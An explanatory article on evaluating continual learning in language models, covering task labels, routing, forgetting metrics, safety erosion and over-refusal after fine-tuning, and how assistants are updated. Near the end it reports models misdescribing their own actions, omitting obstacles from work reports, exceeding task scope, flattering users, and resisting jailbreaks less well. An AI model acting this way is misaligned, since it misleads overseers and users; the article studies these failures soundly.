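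The effect on the answers was much smaller. Diana averaged 42.1 on the three unseen datasets with its learned boundaries and 41.0 with the fixed limit. Joint training on the other eight datasets scored 40.6 on the unseen three, even though it beat Diana on the eight. Joint training is therefore an upper baseline only for tasks in the training sequence.

Scalable Language Model has no such option. The weights in its average always add up to one, so it changes the main model by some mixture of stored increments however unfamiliar the input is. This did little harm in one test. After training on medicine, exam questions and finance, it scored 76.0% on a set of easy science questions, against 74.4% for the original Llama 2 model and 42.6% after sequential fine-tuning. It also scored close to or slightly above the original model on three other public tests. Those tests use short questions of a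 familiar type, and some resemble the exam questions in the training data, so it might do worse on a request for a translation.

A developer who adds a boundary has to decide which mistake matters more. If the boundary is too tight, ordinary refund questions go to the fallback instead of the support adapter, and if it is too loose, the medical adapter may answer questions about contracts.

### Wrong routing and overwritten weights

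A low score without the identity can mean that the router chose badly or that later training damaged the weights. Three scores for each task are enough to separate them:

- A: the score just after the task's own stage, with the right adapter;
- B: the score after the last stage, still with the right adapter;
- C: the score after the last stage, with the router choosing.

The loss from overwriting is A − B, and the loss from routing is B − C. If the support scores are 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78, each loss is 0.06. The company would need to protect its shared weights to recover the first loss and improve its router to recover the second.

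In MoCL and EPI, nothing specific to a task changes after its training stage, so A − B is zero and the whole loss comes from selection. O-LoRA has no selection step, so any loss comes from interference between the updates. Systems that keep training the main model alongside their task-specific prompts can have both kinds of loss.

ProQA, one of the systems that Dai and colleagues tested, is of this last type. It received the correct identity for every test question, so wrong routing can't explain the average of 12.1 points it lost to forgetting on the question-answering datasets. Replaying 50 stored examples from each earlier task reduced the loss to 7.3 points. Diana, which also stores 50 examples per task, lost 6.8 points without being given the task identity. On these datasets, protecting the shared weights seems to have mattered more than knowing the task.

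In class-incremental tests, the longer list of possible answers also lowers scores, and we can estimate by how much from Zheng and colleagues' results. Their method freezes the main model after the first stage and each task's classifier after that task's stage. The scores below are for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. CLINC150 contains 150 types of user request, and in FewRel the model must identify which of 80 relations connects two names in a sentence.

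| Test | CLINC150 | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| Identity supplied, 10 possible answers | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| Identity withheld, new classifier trained on all tasks together | 91.1 | 77.5 |
| Identity withheld, classifiers trained one task at a time | 84.5 | 62.0 |

Withholding the task identity lowered scores by 13.8 points on CLINC150 and 29.3 on FewRel. About half of each loss remained when a new classifier could learn from all the tasks at once, so that half reflects the greater difficulty of classifying without the task identity. The other half arose because the classifiers for different tasks were never trained against one another. This split is approximate because the experiments used slightly different types of classifier.

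### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

Comparing a method that has the task identity with a different method that lacks it doesn't isolate the effect of the identity, because the methods differ in many other ways. Scalable Language Model scored 79.1% on the five datasets without the identity, and Progressive Prompts scored 77.9% with it. Diana scored 55.9 without the identity, and ProQA scored 54.0 with both the identity and replay. These are good results for the newer systems, but they don't show that the identity is worthless. To measure its effect, an experimenter has to hold at least five things fixed.

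The tests with and without the task identity should use the same checkpoint, because changing the model can affect the score more than withholding the identity does. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Progressive Prompts always received the task identity, but it scored 94.8% on CLINC150 with BERT-large and 57.9% with Pythia.

The data, test items and scoring method should also be the same. If the task identity shortens the list of permitted answers, the experimenter should add a test that shortens the list without selecting an adapter. The difference between the score on this test and the score with the full task identity shows what the adapter contributed.

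The prompts with and without the task identity should match word for word. If the labelled version adds "This is a support question", the model receives an instruction as well as a label, and the instruction may help by itself. For a system with adapters, the cleanest method is to pass the identity to the router and leave the text unchanged. A single shared model has no router, so the identity has to be added to the text, and the experimenter should report the added wording.

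The loss from withholding the task identity can also depend on the order of the training stages. MoCL's loss on the T5 benchmark was about 5 points in one order and 28 in another, so a paper that tried only one order could have reported either figure. Testing with and without the task identity on the same set of orders, and publishing the score for each task, would show whether the loss falls mainly on early tasks.

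Finally, both versions should have the same number of parameters, including the router's. AdapterCL trained 262 million parameters in Dai and colleagues' experiments, compared with 223 million for ordinary fine-tuning, and Scalable Language Model needs a second encoder to produce its queries. If only the unlabelled version has such extra parameters, they may hide part of the loss caused by withholding the task identity. The simplest solution is to build the complete system with its router and replace the router's choice with the true identity in one of the two tests.

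## Do the scores show whether an assistant stays safe and capable?

Both settings test only the tasks in the training sequence, whether or not the model is given the task identity. Yang and colleagues define both over the same numbered list of training tasks, and each column of the score matrix belongs to a task on that list. Before its support training began, the company's assistant could already solve arithmetic problems, follow unfamiliar instructions, avoid common falsehoods and refuse to explain how to make a weapon. If the medical stage damaged any of these abilities, AA, BWT and FM would not change in either setting.

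The remedies have the same limitation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that research on regularisation and replay has concentrated on preserving learned tasks rather than alignment, the safe behaviour that developers train into a model before release.

### TRACE's three extra measures

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added tests of these earlier abilities to a sequence of eight training tasks. In order, the tasks are detecting the stance of Chinese social-media posts, classifying financial statements as hawkish or dovish, summarising city council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic problem, and simplifying German news. Each task has 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

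Alongside average accuracy and BWT, they defined separate measures of the change in general ability, instruction following and safety. All three have the same form:

change after stage t = (1/M) Σ_{i=1..M} [R(t,i) − R(0,i)]

R(t,i) is the score on outside test i after stage t, R(0,i) is the starting model's score, and M is the number of tests. The table gives the general-ability scores for two Llama 2 chat models. The replay runs mixed in 10% of the earlier tasks' data and some general alignment data.

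| Test | 7B: start | 7B: sequential | 7B: replay | 13B: start | 13B: sequential | 13B: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 26.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 43.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 40.2 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 49.7 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 46.6 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 54.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Questions in many languages | 23.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
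| Common sense | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Mean change | – | −2.6 | −2.3 | – | −13.3 | −9.3 |
| BWT on the eight trained tasks | – | −8.3 | +2.6 | – | −7.0 | +0.4 |

(The paper's abstract gives the 13B model's fall in maths as 28.8% to 2%, which doesn't match its own table.)

With replay, both models lost almost all their ability to solve school maths problems. BWT, the usual measure of forgetting, did not show this loss and was positive for both. The mean change in general ability can also hide such a loss. After sequential fine-tuning, the 7B model lost 22.6 points in maths, but gains in reading comprehension and in other languages reduced the average loss to 2.6 points.

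The training data may explain part of the maths loss. TRACE's own arithmetic tasks have answers that are just numbers, so the model may have stopped writing out its working, and part of the loss may be spurious forgetting. The reasoning score rose after the science stage, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other stages. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added written reasoning to the training answers, the 7B model scored 12.7 points higher in maths than after ordinary sequential fine-tuning. This version used only 500 examples per task, so lighter training may account for some of the gain.

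For instruction following, GPT-4 compared answers from the trained and original models. When the trained model had been fine-tuned sequentially, GPT-4 rated the original model's answer better 58% of the time and the trained model's better only 12% of the time. For safety, GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 178 requests for hateful content. Most comparisons were ties, and the paper concludes that continual training left safety "largely unaffected".

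### Safety loss after harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on common datasets with no harmful purpose made them less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same pattern for Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on school maths, sentiment classification or code, and treats the loss of safety as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

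One proposed explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models learn to open with a refusal phrase without otherwise changing much. If such a model then trains on thousands of examples that answer immediately, it will probably become less likely to open with "I can't help with that", even if none of the examples is harmful.

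These experiments used a single round of fine-tuning. In a training sequence, each stage can weaken the refusals that survived the last one.

### Safety as a column of the matrix

A safety test fits into the score matrix as one more column, but it can't use BWT's baseline, a(j,j), because the assistant learned to refuse harmful requests before stage 1. The baseline for safety has to be the starting model's score, s(0):

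safety change after stage k = s(k) − s(0)

General reasoning, instruction following and honesty can each have a column of the same kind.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* gives such a column for three TRACE tasks in all six orders. The researchers trained an adapter at each stage and merged it into the model before the next stage. At every checkpoint, including the starting model, they made 240 harmful requests and had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers that were judged harmful, so higher numbers are worse.

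| Order of stages | Before stage 1 | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summarising, science | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, science, summarising | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summarising, code, science | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summarising, science, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, summarising, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Science, code, summarising | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

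Scores were worse at the end of every order than at the start. The mean rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B, and a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B showed a rise from 2.1% to 8.5%. In the first row, about two-thirds of the damage happened in stage 1. A column that starts after stage 1, like the one for the first trained task, would not show this damage.

The effect of a task depended on what came before it. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its rate rose to only 10.4%, but the two sequences that ended with science averaged 47.7%. A company that tested each new dataset separately on the original model could badly underestimate the risk. Training on three successive portions of code data also raised the rate, by 22.9 points on Llama and 17.5 on Mistral, so the damage doesn't require a variety of tasks.

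Meanwhile, the scores on the trained tasks went up. Guo, Wu and Yiu show how misleading such gains can be. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code. Their safety score averages three percentages: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers questions that invite common misconceptions, and how free it is of social bias.

| Method | Safety | Trained domains |
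|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Sequential fine-tuning with adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing 10% safety data into each stage | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

If the domain score is a plain mean of the three trained domains, adding safety as a fourth equal column still produces an average that rises from 51.5 to 57.9 after sequential fine-tuning, because three moderate gains outweigh one very large loss. Safety therefore needs to be reported separately, preferably with a minimum score that the model must meet after every stage.

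A combined safety score also doesn't show which of its parts changed. The fall from 91.4 to 43.6 is a total loss of 143 points across the three percentages it averages. No single percentage can fall by more than 100 points, so the loss of refusals can't explain the whole drop, and truthfulness or bias must also have got worse.

O-LoRA and EWC recovered only 5 and 8.5 points of safety, as expected of methods that protect trained tasks. SafeAnchor instead estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter for safe answers and removes most of each update along those directions. It also tests refusals after each stage and, if they have dropped by more than 5%, retrains briefly on safety examples.

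These results conflict with TRACE's finding on safety. The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict, because Guo and colleagues started from one of the two models that TRACE had tested for safety. The training tasks and the safety tests both differed. TRACE asked only for hateful content, while the 240 requests in the 2026 experiment also covered cybercrime, harassment and weapons. TRACE also compared each answer with the original model's, so two equally bad answers would count as a tie. I would give the later results more weight on this question.

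### Why refusal rates need a companion

An assistant that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it also fails to help with harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds in a garden. Researchers therefore also measure needless refusals, which are the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that a model declines.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* measures both for several kinds of replay. The replay set has 500 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. The training loss is

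loss = task loss + β × (error on the supplied answers) + α × (squared difference from the starting model's raw outputs)

Setting β to 1 trains the model on the supplied refusals and helpful answers. Setting α to 1 trains it to keep responding to these examples as the starting model did. The table gives percentages after the last stage, averaged over three orders. Lower is better in every column. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are sets of harmless requests.

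| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: XSTest refusals | Llama: OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Matching the starting model | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
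| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Without replay, Llama refused both harmful and harmless requests less often. Its harmful answers increased more than sixfold, but its needless refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, which many users would welcome. Either score alone would give a misleading picture of the training's effect.

After training on the supplied answers, Mistral gave almost no harmful answers, but it refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Adding the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals helps to distinguish better judgement from greater caution, although the sum is crude because a harmful answer may matter far more than a needless refusal. Mistral's total rose only from 65.1 to 67.4 with OR-Bench-hard, but fell from 56.9 to 29.0 with XSTest. Whether its judgement appears to have improved therefore depends on which harmless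 requests the tester chooses, so testing with one set isn't enough.

None of this shows up in the scores on the trained tasks. Mistral's final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every kind of replay tested and with none. The mix of examples in the replay set mattered more. In two task orders on Mistral, a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests cut needless refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

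Automated judges produced all these percentages, and no human checked the judges for errors. The requests were also fixed, so an attacker who rewrites a request until it works would probably get more harmful answers.

### Methods that stay close to the starting model

Training a model to match its starting version is one way to limit how much its behaviour changes. Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect without a special penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new learning and forgetting. They trained on each task separately rather than in sequence. Their six tests of older abilities covered common sense (two tests), factual knowledge, truthfulness, strict instruction following and programming, but none measured refusals.

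In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve based on the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL-based curve explained 71%. In the toy experiment, it was also possible to work out which correct labels were closest to the original network's own answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers a model trains on, not from the algorithm.

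Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this idea when a developer has example answers but no reward. One model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees the question x and an expert's example answer c. As the student, it sees only the question. The student writes an answer y, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's:

loss = KL(π_student(y|x) ‖ π_teacher(y|x,c))

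The student trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. In a tool-use test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the teacher chose the correct tool call every time when given an example, compared with 42% of the time without it. The perfect score is less impressive because the example contains a correct answer, but all 50 reasoning traces checked by hand were sound. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

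They then trained one model on three skills in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, and they report that it also kept unrelated older abilities. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. Their plot of the three skills sets the starting model's accuracy to 0 and the best accuracy achieved to 1, so it shows the pattern but not the size of each drop in percentage points.

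Neither method guarantees safe behaviour. A model can stay close to its original answers on tool-use prompts and still change its response to a request for malware. The KL measure on the new task doesn't include such requests. Staying close to the original model also preserves its faults. When Mistral learned to match its starting outputs, it still gave harmful answers to 46.7% of harmful requests, compared with 52.1% for the starting model.

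### Does the task label change the safety result?

A harmful request belongs to none of the company's three training tasks, so a task-incremental test has no correct label for it. This hardly matters for a single shared model, but if the assistant has a frozen main model and removable adapters, the label determines which adapter, if any, is loaded. The main model keeps all its original restraints when no adapter is loaded, but it may lose some of them with the support adapter.

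*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* did not directly test a system that keeps a separate adapter for each task, since it merged its adapters permanently, but its first-stage results come close. Each model after stage 1 is the original model plus one adapter, which is what such a system would load. Without an adapter, Llama gave harmful answers to 5.8% of harmful requests. This rose to 10.4% with the science adapter, 28.7% with the summarising adapter and 30.4% with the code adapter. Removing the adapter would restore the original weights, and so the 5.8% rate.

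If harmful requests reached the three adapters equally often, the average would be 23.2%, compared with 33.5% when all three are merged. Keeping the adapters separate would therefore avoid some of the accumulated damage, but not the damage each adapter does alone. The difference is smaller on Mistral, with 64.3% for separate adapters and 68.7% for merged ones.

A router that detects unfamiliar requests could send them to the unmodified model. If it sent 80% of harmful requests there and spread the rest evenly over the adapters, Llama's rate would be about 9.3%. But an attacker could disguise a harmful request as a coding question to reach the code adapter, so an average over ordinary requests may be too optimistic.

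A direct test would give the same harmful and harmless requests to the system with no adapter, with each adapter, and with the router choosing the adapter. The worst adapter's results matter most, because a user who can influence the label or the router can deliberately select it.

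## Which setting better reflects a deployed assistant?

Dai and colleagues argue that practical applications usually resemble the domain-incremental setting, because the system has no task identity for most of its inputs. For example, a customer who types "my refund is late" into a company's assistant does not attach a task label. But some products can identify the task before processing the text, because the user pressed a "Summarise" button, logged in to a particular customer account, or sent the request to an endpoint (a network address for software) that serves a single function.

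A third view is that neither setting fits, since real requests mix tasks and change gradually. Van de Ven and colleagues come close to this view when they write that real problems are often more complex and intertwined than their own example, in which digits vary in two ways at once. But they recommend breaking such a problem into parts and identifying the setting of each part, so they still use the settings.

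Dai and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim. They cite the 2022 paper that restated the three settings, which has no data on how people use language models. Their experiments also don't closely resemble the use of a real assistant, because the system is missing the name of a dataset, which no customer would know. Records of real use would test the claim better.

### What people ask a general assistant

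OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a 2025 working paper on consumer use. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 29% of messages in June 2025 asked for practical guidance, 24% sought information, and 24% concerned writing. Tutoring alone made up roughly 10%, and programming 4.2%.

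So one text box receives many kinds of request, and users don't label them, which supports Dai and colleagues. But the researchers sorted the messages with an automated classifier, which works only if the broad topic is usually clear from the text. For a single shared model, withholding the label therefore probably makes little difference on most messages. The difficult messages are ambiguous, like the one from the customer who has felt dizzy since starting the tablets, and we can't tell from topic shares how common those are.

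The mix of requests also differs greatly between products. In Anthropic's September 2025 report on the use of Claude, coding made up about 36% of conversations on its chat site, while the figure for programming on ChatGPT was 4.2%. The two companies define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A test based on the requests made to one assistant could therefore give a very misleading estimate of how well another performs.

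The mix within one product changes too. United Nations University reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on writing, 0.70 on seeking information and 0.80 on everything else. With the earlier mix, its average over all messages is

0.36 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.822

and with the later mix it is

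0.24 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.70 + 0.52 × 0.80 = 0.800

The average falls by 2.2 points although the model hasn't changed at all. Someone who watched only the live average might diagnose forgetting.

This drift supports the third view only in part. Task-free learning concerns gradual change in the training data, whereas the drift here is in the requests, which can change while the model's weights stay fixed. A changing mix of requests also doesn't imply that labels are missing. If customers must press "refund", "delivery" or "repair", a help desk knows the category of each message even when its traffic shifts every week.

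### When the product knows the task

A task-incremental test matches the on-device models described in Apple's 2024 account well. One language model of about 3 billion parameters stays frozen, and a feature such as summarising emails has its own adapter, which the device loads when the user needs that feature. The feature identifies the task, so the system doesn't need a router to infer it.

The match holds only until the underlying model is updated. Apple tells outside developers that an adapter works with only one version of the model, so they have to train a new adapter for each update. Between updates, a feature's evaluation curve is flat by construction because neither the model nor the adapter changes. An update changes both, so the old score is no longer evidence of how the new system performs, and the developer has to test every feature again, including those nobody meant to change.

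Even a perfect label usually solves only part of the problem. Suppose the company puts its summarising function behind a button and trains it on customer emails, then medical letters, then contracts. The button identifies the function, but the system isn't told which of the three kinds of text the user has pasted. The test is therefore task-incremental for the function and domain-incremental for the text.

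A product's label can also be wrong, which the standard task-incremental test doesn't allow for. A user might press "Summarise" and paste an email that ends "Can I still cancel this?" The system loads the summarising adapter, but the user wanted support. If 5% of button presses are wrong in this way, a test that uses only correct labels overstates the score, just as a test that ignores a router's mistakes does.

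Customer accounts identify the customer rather than the task. If a company trains one model for a law firm and another for a clinic, the login always selects the right model. It doesn't show whether the clinic wants a letter summarised or an invoice explained, so the requests within each account are still unlabelled. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a similar product, Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's model configured for lawyers. It scored higher than the general version on a legal benchmark. The article doesn't specify whether the configuration changes the weights, the instructions or the tools, so the result is weak evidence for the value of a separate legal module.

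Separate weights for each customer may not be available for the newest models. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a product directory, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. A customer who wanted a specialised version would have to rely on written instructions and supplied documents. The weights would then contain nothing specific to that customer for later training to overwrite, though a new version of the shared model may still follow the same instructions less well.

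### When a router has to choose

The best-known router in a consumer assistant arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, it chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour. OpenAI didn't disclose the router's architecture or training.

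This router differs from the ones in continual-learning papers, despite the shared name. It estimated how much work a request needed, so a refund question and a medical question of equal difficulty could go to the same model. It is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT kept a separate module for each stage of training. The router also used information that isn't in the prompt. Once users reached their usage limits, it sent their requests to smaller versions of the models. A tester with a new account would therefore miss the smaller models that regular users get.

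Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed faulty routing after complaints, and quoted a software founder who said the product felt like magic when the router chose well and broken when it didn't. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. If he was right, the score for such an answer couldn't be attributed to a single model.

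Within months, OpenAI withdrew the router from users of the free tier and the cheap Go subscription, who would now get the fast model by default and could select reasoning from a menu. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to a release note of December 11, 2025. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* reproduces OpenAI's explanation that the change was meant to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short secondary summary, also gives the commercial reason that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months and daily use of the product had suffered. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router at that point.

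As a result, two people who sent ChatGPT the same question in late December 2025 could have had their models selected in different ways. The system inferred which model to use for a subscriber, while a free user's model was set by default or chosen from a menu before the system processed the question. A report of a "ChatGPT" test that omits the plan, date and menu setting is missing information as important as whether a benchmark supplies the task label.

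Later releases also rely on users to choose a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. A developer who calls one of them by name makes that choice before any prompt arrives. The name specifies which model to run, but not what the request is for.

### Long jobs that mix tasks

Neither setting was designed for an agent, a system that carries out a job over many steps with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. IBTimes UK describes a benchmark task for agents in which the model uses expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme to calculate its spending on medical transport. The model must first decide which figures are relevant. A label such as "finance" would fit the whole job but would be of little help in choosing a component for each step.

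Small losses in one skill can also grow over a long job. Suppose a job takes five reading steps, three calculations and two pieces of writing, with success rates per step of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. If the steps succeed independently and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes

0.98⁵ × 0.95³ × 0.90² = 0.63

of its jobs. If an update lowers the success rate for calculations from 0.95 to 0.85, the share of completed jobs falls to 0.45. The average over the three skills falls by only 3.3 points, while the completion rate falls by 18. Real agents do repair some mistakes, so the actual loss may be smaller, but a table of separate skills can't show how much smaller.

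Consistency also matters when people delegate the same job repeatedly. A company that runs the same report every month needs to know how often the model is right on every attempt. On the benchmark with the Medicaid assignment, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always got the same questions right, to about 91%, if every question were equally difficult.

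The table matches each type of deployment with a test. The second column lists only the information the system has apart from the text of the request.

| Deployment | Known at test time | Fitting setting |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Account settings and earlier messages, but no task label | Domain-incremental, with a realistic mix that includes ambiguous and unfamiliar requests |
| Fixed-function feature | The function, from a button or endpoint | Task-incremental for the function; domain-incremental for the kinds of text within it |
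| Customer-specific model | The customer, from the account | Identity supplied to select the model; domain-incremental for requests within the account |
| Routed system | Sometimes a plan, a menu choice or a usage limit | Identity withheld and the router included; a second test with the correct choice supplied, to locate the errors |
| Agent on long mixed work | The tools and permissions for the whole job | Neither alone: whole jobs without labels for the steps, plus domain-incremental tests of single skills |

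For a general assistant with one shared model, the domain-incremental setting is the better default, as long as the test prompts reveal no more about the task than customers' messages do. The task-incremental setting is realistic for products in which something outside the text reliably selects which model component to use.

### How developers update assistants

Both settings also assume a chain, in which the model for stage k starts from the weights that stage k−1 produced. *COPR* (2024), which proposes a method for learning human preferences in stages, writes this assumption into its mathematics. If π_{t−1}(y|x) is the probability that the previous model gives answer y to prompt x, the best model after stage t is

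π_t(y|x) = π_{t−1}(y|x) × exp(r_t(x,y) / β) / Z_t(x)

Here r_t is the reward that encodes the new preferences, β controls how close the model stays to the previous one during training, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the company's starting model is equally likely to give a short or a detailed reply to a refund question. Raters in stage 1 favour short replies, which earn a reward of 1. Raters in stage 2 favour detailed replies, which earn a reward of 2. All other rewards are zero, and β is 1. If the company trains the model on stage 1 and then continues from that model in stage 2, the final odds of a detailed reply are e^(2−1), or 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If it instead trains the starting model on the stage 2 preferences alone, the odds are e², or 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

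The starting point therefore affects the result even in the ideal case. But if the company goes back to the starting model and trains it on the sum of both rewards, it gets the same 73% as with the chain. Two different histories can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from an assistant's answers alone whether its developer continued from the last version. *COPR* describes retraining on all past data as an existing, expensive practice, so the chain isn't the only realistic history.

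Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 gives an unusually detailed history, though of much older models. Meta produced five versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new batches of human preferences came in. It fine-tuned each version up to RLHF-V3 only on the best answers sampled from the previous version. General quality kept improving, but RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, a form of replay, and reported that this solved the problem.

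In the Llama 2 case, a task label would have given the model no new information, because a request for a rhyming poem already specifies the task. The score matrix would also have had no column for poetry, because poetry wasn't a stage in Meta's training sequence. Meta noticed the decline in rhyming by reading the model's output and published no figures, so the size of the decline is unknown.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows a similar gap in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, the company released a version that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained that May that several changes had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that together they had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The offline tests looked good, and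 users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. According to the same account, OpenAI usually takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on example answers and then applies reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish that each update continued from the one before, so there isn't enough evidence to call the episode "forgetting".

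Some products do come close to a continuous stream. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a checkpoint, collected data on which suggestions people accepted, and trained on those data. Release and collection took about two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and people accepted them 28% more often. The model's function is fixed and known, while the code, the programming language and the user's habits keep changing, with no labels to mark the changes. This is perhaps the closest real match to domain-incremental learning with blurred stages. With releases this frequent, users could experience a stability gap.

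The recent history of OpenAI's largest models is harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch text from September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back. It had improved in one respect, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in that it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

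This could have been a loss caused by later training, if GPT-6.1 started from GPT-6 and training for persistence damaged its restraint. It could equally have come from a separate training run with a different balance of rewards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 and apply more reinforcement learning to it for later GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, therefore plausibly descends from the shelved model. But OpenAI may not have followed that plan, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch without identifying the checkpoint from which training began.

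A comparison between releases doesn't need that information. For any fixed test j, the change is

release change = score of the new release on j − score of the old release on j

The formula resembles backward transfer but doesn't identify the cause. A negative value is a regression whether the developer overwrote an old skill or trained the new model separately. To call it forgetting, one must at least know that the second model started from the first model's weights.

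GPT-6.2 Astra shows small regressions alongside its gains when its results are reported this way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), and it adjusted their refusals in response.

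Users can rarely compare a new model with the one it replaced for long. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A company that builds on an assistant should therefore save its own test questions and the old model's answers before it loses access to that model.

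### Why the test weights matter

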